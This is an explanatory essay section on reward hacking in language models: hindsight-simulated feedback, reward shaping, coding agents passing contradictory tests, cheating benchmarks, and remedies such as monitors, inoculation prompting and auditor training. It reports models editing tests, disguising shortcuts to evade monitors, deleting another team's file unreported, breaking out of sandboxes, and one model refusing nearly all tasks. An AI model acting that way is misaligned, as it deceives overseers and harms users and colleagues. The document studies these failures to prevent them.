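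A user's beliefs affect what the user does, and so what happens to them. Beliefs also affect what the user expects to happen, which is all they can rate straight after a conversation, so an assistant can raise that rating just by making the user too optimistic. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) try to keep the useful first effect and remove the harmful second one.

In *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation* (RLHS), another model simulates the user's decision and its consequences, and the rater sees both before giving feedback. The simulator predicts the consequences without relying on the assistant's description, so the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating to it. MONA withholds results from the overseer because the shortcut it guards against works through later results rather than the rater's expectations.

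The main test was a simulated shop. The chatbot knew the features of three products, and the customer had to ask about them. A customer who bought nothing had a utility of 0, and one who bought a product without the required feature had −1. For a suitable purchase, utility was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $500 when the cheapest suitable product cost $400 had a utility of 0.8.

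As a chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, simulated customers' satisfaction rose while their utility fell below zero. In one case, a customer wanted an 8K television, but none of the three on offer was 8K. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that two of them were, while the one trained with hindsight said that none were.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of the two chatbots. The participants rated the service from 1 to 5, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again.

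| Chatbot trained on | First rating | Rating after the outcome | Utility | Regretted the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot.

Shopping is an easy case for simulated hindsight, because the simulator has a complete list of features and the customer has one clear requirement. Nobody has such a list for advice about a marriage or a career. If the simulator leaves out a consequence, the assistant again gets no reward for considering it. Following up with real users, for example after a month, would avoid the simulator's errors, but it would take longer, and other events in the users' lives would add noise to their ratings.

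### Allowing for how the model will respond

The remedies so far change what the reward measures. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) recommends changing how the developer presents a preference to the model. It treats training as a *Stackelberg game*, in which one player moves first, anticipating the other's response. The developer first chooses a reward, and the model responds by increasing the reward it receives while staying close to its original behaviour.

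If the original model gives answer *y* with probability p(y), and the reward is r(y), the best response gives it with a probability proportional to

p(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. In their example, β is 1 and a model gives politically slanted answers 90% of the time and neutral ones 10%. The user values a slanted answer at 1 and a neutral one at 2.

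| Reward for slanted and neutral answers | Slanted | Neutral | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 90% | 10% | 1.10 |
| 1 and 2, the user's true values | 77% | 23% | 1.23 |
| 0 and 3 | 31% | 69% | 1.69 |

A reward that exaggerates the user's preference serves the user better than an accurate one, because it offsets the model's original tendency. Wang and colleagues prove that, when rewards must lie between 0 and a maximum, the best scheme gives the maximum to every answer whose value to the user is above a threshold and 0 to every answer below it. The threshold equals the average value the user ends up receiving. In the example, it is 1.69, which lies between the two answers' values.

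In tests on two language models, a smoothed version of this scheme earned the highest average reward in every setting. GPT-4 rated its answers at least as good as those of three alternatives in about 67% to 70% of comparisons. These figures include ties, so the advantage may be modest.

The calculation assumes that the learned reward equals the user's real benefit. If flattery has swayed the raters, the exaggerated reward does more harm than the plain one. Suppose the reward model values a flattering answer at 2 and a frank one at 1, the true benefits are 1 and 2, and the original model flatters 10% of the time. Training on the plain reward raises flattery to 23%, and training on the exaggerated reward raises it to 69%. The user's average benefit falls from 1.9 to 1.77 with the plain reward and to 1.31 with the exaggerated one. The maximum reward limits how far training can shift the model,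 but the shift is still toward flattery.

### When approval is the best evidence there is

Developers can reasonably reply that they have no better measure than users' approval. Users know their own aims and circumstances, and nobody else can easily tell whether a condolence letter had the right tone. OpenAI still considers thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A developer who overrules users' ratings also has to decide what is good for users, and may decide badly.

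The shopping study supports part of this reply. Among people who used the chatbot trained with hindsight, those who gave higher first ratings also tended to have higher utility (p = 0.0005). Liang and colleagues found no significant relationship among people who used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings (p = 0.47). First ratings were apparently much less informative about utility when the chatbot had been trained to raise them. This resembles the fall in correlation that Courty and Marschke looked for at the training agencies, although the shopping study compared two chatbots rather than results before and after a reward was introduced.

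The objection is a good reason to collect approval, but a weaker reason to train hard on it. How much weight approval deserves depends on the request. When someone wants a birthday poem, approval is close to the outcome itself, so the assistant should learn to please. But if a user asks whether a mole looks dangerous, their relief at a reassuring answer is almost no evidence that the answer is right, and a developer would do better to have doctors check a sample of the answers.

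## Coding agents rewarded for passing tests

A program is easier to check than medical advice, because a computer can run it. Coding agents are language models that write and run code largely on their own. Developers train them on tasks that come with *unit tests*, each of which runs the agent's program on a certain input and compares the result with an expected answer. The developer wants a program that works, and measures that outcome by whether the program passes the tests.

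If the tests are sound, a correct program passes, so a capable agent mostly controls the measure. But developers need very large numbers of training tasks, and some of these are broken. A test may contain a wrong expected answer or check for something the instructions never mentioned. Honest work cannot pass such a test, so *k* in the two-action model is zero. The formula for the best reward strength then also gives zero, and any stronger reward encourages only shortcuts.

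Suppose a model attempts each task 16 times, scoring 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Suppose also that training subtracts the average of those 16 scores from each attempt's score, as DeepSeek's method does.

| Task | What happens in 16 attempts | Credit for each pass | Credit for each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound but hard | 4 honest passes, 12 honest failures | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Broken | 16 honest failures | – | 0 |
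| Broken | 1 pass by a shortcut, 15 honest failures | +0.94 | −0.06 |

A broken task, meaning one that no honest attempt can pass, has no effect on the model as long as every attempt is honest. Once one attempt passes by using a shortcut, training makes the shortcut more likely and honest work slightly less likely, and no honest pass can offset this. A sound task that is far too hard for the model has almost the same effect.

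### Tests that contradict the instructions

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made coding tasks impossible to see what leading models would do. They used 103 puzzles from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and 349 tasks from SWE-bench, which asks for repairs to real software. Each task had two impossible versions. For example, if the correct answer for the input 2 was 4, the test in one version required 5, and the tests in the other required both 4 and 5. A language model changed the tests, and the researchers discarded any SWE-bench task whose new tests still passed with the original correct solution or an unchanged program.

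The table shows how often three models passed repair tasks with contradictory tests. The agents' instructions were to follow the written specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent could pass only by violating these instructions, so the pass rate directly measures cheating.

| Model | Strict instructions | Looser instructions | Strict instructions and a way to call for a person |
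|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 66% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50% | 55% | a much smaller fall |
| o3 | 49% | – | 12% |

When the researchers changed only one expected answer, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the repairs but on only 2.9% of the puzzles.

The wording of the instructions affected cheating most on the puzzles. When told to implement the specification and not to modify the tests, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated on more than 85% of the contradictory puzzles. Instructions to stop and explain any faulty test cut this rate to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. The stricter wording did not significantly change scores on the original puzzles.

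Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero, but agents also did worse on the original tasks, since tests help show what a program should do. Giving agents read-only access to the tests kept their ordinary performance and prevented them from cheating by editing the tests. This helped most with Claude Opus 4.1. Claude models had edited the tests in more than 79% of their sampled successful cheats on contradictory repairs. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, such as writing code that recognised a test and returned the expected answer.

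Agents could submit up to ten times and learned which tests had failed. Averaged over all the models, this raised the pass rate on ordinary repairs from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on contradictory ones from 33% to 38%. Feedback therefore helps honest work a little, but it also gives agents more chances to cheat after their honest attempts fail.

More capable models generally cheated more, although two newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. The general trend may partly reflect skill, because a model that tries to cheat and fails counts as honest. Cheating was also more common on tasks whose original versions were easier, which surprised the researchers.

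These figures do not measure how often agents cheat in ordinary work, because every task was impossible. If 2% of a company's tasks had contradictory tests and an agent cheated on half of those, it would cheat on 1% of all the company's tasks, plus any tasks with consistent tests on which it also took shortcuts.

Later models have improved on Anthropic's own set of impossible coding problems. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the company's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45% of them, or 37.5% when the instructions warned against it. The later Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% without the warning and 20% with it. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, a warning raised Opus 4.6's rate from 24% to 31.6% but lowered Mythos Preview's from 13.3% to 3.8%. A warning that works on one model may therefore not work on another.

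### How often current models game their tests

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, began to document the problem in early 2025. The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI* reports that METR found gaming in about 1–2% of o3's test runs. In one case, o3 interfered with the timing of its program to make it appear faster than it was. In June, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) added examples from several developers' models. The models disavowed such strategies when asked, so METR concluded that they had not simply misunderstood what users wanted.

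Some results from 2026 were much worse. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by a non-profit research institute, cites METR's finding that Opus 4.6 tried to game the task in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of a test called MirrorCode. The survey also describes how the software company Cursor used a second model to audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, Opus 4.8 had looked up a known solution instead of working one out. The auditor may have made mistakes, but at that rate the score would be a poor measure of Opus 4.8's ability to repair software.

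Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests the safety of AI models, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of current models, on 1 December 2026. For each of 20 models, the tracker gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that developers cannot train on them. It pays for the tests itself and controls what it publishes, though it also does private work for AI developers.

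Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes the scenarios, which take place in 11 simulated environments. Each agent attempts each variant five times. An agent can cheat by tampering with the scorer, by reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or by crossing a boundary it was supposed to respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report this.

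The table combines rates from Gray Swan's page with others from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, a news report on the launch.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
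| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Cheating rates among Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so the rate can vary widely within one company. The averages also don't show which scenarios the cheating occurs in. A model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would average 4%, as would a model that cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario, but the two would need very different fixes.

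Cheating rates can vary greatly with the set of tasks. CheatBench, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, also found that Claude Opus 5.5 cheated least, but 11% of the time. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives 39% for the next best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, and 75–78% for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which tested 13 models on multi-step tasks, rates ranged from 0% to 13.9%. Such tests are therefore more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often a model will cheat in a particular company's work.

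Low rates may also understate how often models misbehave. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), which covers a related kind of misconduct, warns that results can mislead when models get better at recognising a test. Gray Swan's private scenarios prevent models from memorising answers, but a model might still notice that it is being tested.

Agents that work together can also pick up cheating from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. When agents knew that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

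Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. Seeing a cheat succeed also made agents more likely to cheat on a new problem, where they could not see any teammate's work. The cheating rate on that problem was 70% among agents who had previously seen a cheat succeed and 32% among those whose earlier record had been empty. This suggests that a company should delete cheats from the records its agents share, since agents can still copy cheats that are marked as rejected.

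### What else a model learns from cheating

Developers also worry that a model that learns to cheat on tests will learn to behave badly elsewhere. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported evidence of this. They gave a model documents about ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from the company's real training. Scores on all six of their tests for broader misconduct rose at about the time the model began to cheat successfully in more than 2% of its attempts.

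The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes a model that considered harmful goals, cooperated with imaginary criminals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misconduct. Further training on human feedback made the model behave well in conversation but not in programming, so a developer who tested it only in conversation would have missed the problem.

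In August 2026 Anthropic researchers described a larger experiment, in which they trained a model the size of the company's Opus models on 80 production environments that they knew an agent could game. In simulated security tests, the trained model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems to get the answers. It also tried to evade monitoring, and it gave dangerous biological advice when a grader seemed likely to reward it. The version of the model from before this training never made an unauthorised attack.

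The misconduct was narrower than in the 2025 experiment. The model behaved well when no grader was apparent or when misbehaving would not earn a high reward. The researchers found no research sabotage or attempts at self-preservation. The model seemed to pursue a high score on its current task even if getting one caused a great deal of harm. Its good behaviour elsewhere made the problem hard to detect with ordinary tests.

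The researchers tentatively concluded that gaming in training may have contributed to recent security incidents. METR investigated the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face and found that its main purpose seemed to be learning how the evaluation's scorer worked, not stealing the answers. That is consistent with seeking a high score, but it does not show what the agents had learned in training.

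In two other experiments, cheating spread less to other kinds of misconduct. A team in the MATS research fellowship trained two openly available models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, on coding tasks with many kinds of loophole. The team gave the models no documents about cheating, so they had to discover it through reinforcement learning alone. Both learned to cheat often, including on some tasks unlike those in training. But the training made essentially no difference to their results on Anthropic's six tests of broader misconduct.

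The UK government's AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's 2025 experiment more closely, using open models and documents about cheating. The models cheated consistently, but other misconduct appeared only in some models and some runs. Even in the clearest cases, the overall misconduct score was about 4–12%.

Several differences could explain the conflicting results. Documents about cheating may teach a model to associate it with bad character. Training on many different loopholes may teach a set of separate tricks instead of a general habit. The choice of model may also matter. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found that Qwen models learned to cheat very slowly unless asked to look for loopholes. However, the MATS team found that both of its models did begin to misbehave broadly after training on insecure code.

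The evidence is more consistent that cheating in training leads to more cheating, including more harmful cheating. In *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers trained a model to imitate shortcuts that did minor harm. On tasks where the shortcut did serious harm, the model then cheated successfully 78% of the time, up from 28%. All the tasks were artificial and had a similar structure, so the increase might be smaller in real work.

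### Repairing the tasks

A designer can prevent some of this by removing broken tasks before training. Two easy checks find many of them by confirming that a known correct solution passes the tests and that an unchanged program fails them. Zhong and colleagues used these checks in reverse.

If there is no known solution, a designer who drops every task the model never passes would also remove tasks that are merely hard. A model with a 1% chance of solving a task has an 85% chance of failing 16 times in a row. The tasks just beyond a model's ability may be the ones it can learn most from.

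A sound task can also have a loophole, which is harder to find because someone has to think of it first. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, a system that directs coding agents to look for ways to score on a benchmark without doing the work. The agents are guided by eight kinds of flaw that had caused past incidents. The designer can then repair the loopholes they find before any model earns a reward for using them.

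Designers will probably never repair every loophole. The Anthropic researchers who ran the 2026 experiment expect loopholes to get harder to eliminate as models improve, because a more capable model can find flaws that the audit missed. A designer could therefore also include a few deliberately impossible tasks and never reward a pass on them. A rise in passes on those tasks would show that the model had started to cheat.

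### Credit for reporting that a task cannot be done

When a task is broken, the most useful thing an agent can do is report the fault. An ordinary pass-or-fail reward scores this report the same as a failure. A designer could instead give the report a reward of *h*, where a pass earns 1, but choosing *h* involves a trade-off.

If the agent has a chance *q* of solving a task honestly, it scores higher on average by giving up whenever *q* is below *h*. With *h* at 0.3, it would abandon every sound task that it could solve less than 30% of the time. But the credit for a report also has to exceed the average score from a shortcut. If a monitor catches 60% of shortcuts and gives those a score of 0, a shortcut earns 0.4 on average, so *h* has to be above 0.4. If a caught shortcut instead scores −1, the average falls to −0.2, and even a very small credit is enough. The penalty therefore lets the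 designer reward honest reports without encouraging agents to give up.

The designer could also plant tasks known to be broken, and give a report full credit only if it is correct. Suppose an agent would have a 50% chance of passing if the task were sound. If it thinks the task is broken with probability *p*, reporting earns *p* on average and trying earns (1 − *p*)/2. Reporting earns more only when *p* is above one third, so the agent has a reason to keep working until it has fairly good evidence of a fault.

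GPT-5 and o3 cheated far less when they could call for a person, which shows that an honest way out can help, though it helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. OpenAI had already trained GPT-5 to admit its limits or ask for clarification when a task was impossibly large or unclear, but the model still cheated on more than half of the contradictory repairs when it had no explicit way to stop. These results come from giving the option to models that were already trained, so they do not show what giving credit for using it during training would achieve.

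Agents may also learn to give up too easily. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* that a coding model they trained without an auditor came to decline nearly every task.

### Permission to cheat during training

*Inoculation prompting* is meant to limit what a model learns from the loopholes that remain, by telling it during training that shortcuts are allowed. The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's 2025 experiment, this greatly reduced the broader misconduct, while strict warnings against shortcuts increased it. Anthropic's explanation is that a model that cheats with permission is not doing anything wrong, so it does not learn to connect cheating with deceit and sabotage.

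This is consistent with Zhong and colleagues' finding that strict instructions reduced cheating, because they tested models whose training was over. During training, the reward still reinforces shortcuts regardless of the instructions, so a model given a strict warning learns to disobey it.

The MATS team's results support only part of this explanation. When the team added a severe warning partway through training, cheating fell for a while and then rose again, and the models never mentioned the warning in their reasoning. They had apparently learned to ignore it. But they did not develop broader misconduct, so disobeying a warning does not always lead to it.

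Inoculation also doesn't remove the incentive to cheat. A model may still learn shortcuts during training when it could have learned to program better, and the developer has to rely on it to stop cheating once the permission is gone. Anthropic says it already uses the method. Inoculation seems most useful as a second defence, for loopholes the developer has failed to find.

### Penalties from monitors

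A developer can have a second model read each attempt and penalise any cheating it finds, but this monitor can miss some. In the tests by Zhong and colleagues, monitors caught 86–89% of cheats on the puzzles but only 42–65% on the repairs. Some agents gave plausible excuses for the cheats that got through, such as claiming that the wrong behaviour kept the program compatible with older versions.

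In *EvilGenie*, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that a model detected clear cases of cheating very well, and that extra hidden tests added little. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection* (2026) used 517 records of coding attempts covering 54 kinds of cheating. The best monitor, GPT-5.2, caught 45% of the cheats when it judged each attempt alone and 63% when it could compare attempts. A designer should therefore let the monitor compare several attempts at the same task, though it may still miss more than a third of the cheating.

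Penalizing detected cheating can make undetected cheating more common. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of crude shortcuts but only 40% of those with a plausible excuse. The agent scores 1 for an uncaught shortcut and −1 for a caught one.

| Attempt at a broken task | Chance of being caught | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Honest failure | – | 0 |
| Crude shortcut | 90% | −0.8 |
| Shortcut with a plausible excuse | 40% | +0.2 |

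Training will push the model from the crude shortcut toward the disguised one. The monitor will then report less cheating, which the developer may take as a sign of success. Mantas Mazeika, a CheatBench co-author, told IT Brew that developers might be inadvertently training models to hide their cheating in this way. The loan experiment described earlier shows that a model can also learn to hide a shortcut without pressure from a monitor.

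Raising the penalty from 1 to 2 would also deter the disguised shortcut, because its average reward would fall to −0.2. But if the monitor caught a shortcut only 5% of the time, it would take a penalty of 19 to bring that shortcut's average reward down to zero. If the monitor also wrongly flagged 5% of honest passes, the same penalty would reduce their average reward to zero. Heavy penalties therefore work only when the monitor very rarely flags honest passes.

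Developers can avoid the pressure to conceal cheating by keeping the monitor's verdict out of the reward and using it only to find tasks that need repair. Alternatively, they can train the model to disclose what it is doing. *Beyond the Black Box*, by Siegel and Turpin, describes a method from the company Scale that teaches a model to state when a hint in its instructions has influenced its answer. After further training that rewarded following the hints, the model still followed them but almost always said so. The hints were simple, such as a professor's supposed opinion, so it is unclear whether the method would also reveal cheating in a large coding task.

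### Training an auditor along with the solver

A model in training can learn to get around a fixed monitor. Agarwal and colleagues instead train two models together, a *solver* that writes the answer and an *auditor* that decides whether to check it. They borrow the idea from the economics of law enforcement, where inspectors also need an incentive to do their job.

Let *m* be what the solver gains from a shortcut, and *d* how much its reward falls when an audit exposes one. The auditor earns *c* for each shortcut it catches, loses *f* for each false accusation, and pays *i* for each audit. If the solver is honest too often, audits are not worth their cost, and if the auditor checks too seldom, shortcuts pay. Neither gains by changing its behaviour when

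share of answers audited = m / d

share of honest answers = (c − i) / (c + f)

The table applies these formulas to some invented numbers, with *m* = 0.5, *i* = 0.1 and *f* = 0.5 throughout.

| Change | d | c | Answers audited | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 1 | 25% | 60% |
| Heavier penalty for the solver | 5 | 1 | 10% | 60% |
| Larger reward for the auditor | 2 | 4 | 25% | 87% |

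Penalizing the solver more heavily for shortcuts deters them only temporarily. The auditor then has fewer to catch and checks less often, until shortcuts are worth taking again. Rewarding the auditor more for each catch does make the solver more honest in the long run, because checking remains worthwhile even when shortcuts are rare.

In practice, training may never settle at this balance, because the two models keep reacting to each other. Agarwal and colleagues therefore add a program that adjusts the rewards during training, trying different sets and favouring those that lead to the results the designer values most. In their first, simplified example, a correct answer that the auditor leaves alone is worth 1 to the designer, a mistake that the auditor catches 0.5, a refusal to answer 0.1, a false accusation −0.3, and a missed mistake −1.

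They tested the method on a small coding model, Qwen2.5-7B. It reduced hallucinations, meaning wrong answers the model presents as correct, by 52% compared with the best alternative. On LiveCodeBench, it reduced them by 32% compared with a fixed pass-or-fail reward. The solver also avoided the near-total refusal they had seen without an auditor.

This is promising for mistakes that a model states confidently, but it is only indirect evidence about test gaming by much larger agents. The solver and auditor might learn to collude, a risk that Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge. The formulas above also assume that the audit is correct. If the audit relied on the same broken tests, it would count honest work as a mistake, and the auditor would earn a reward for reporting it.
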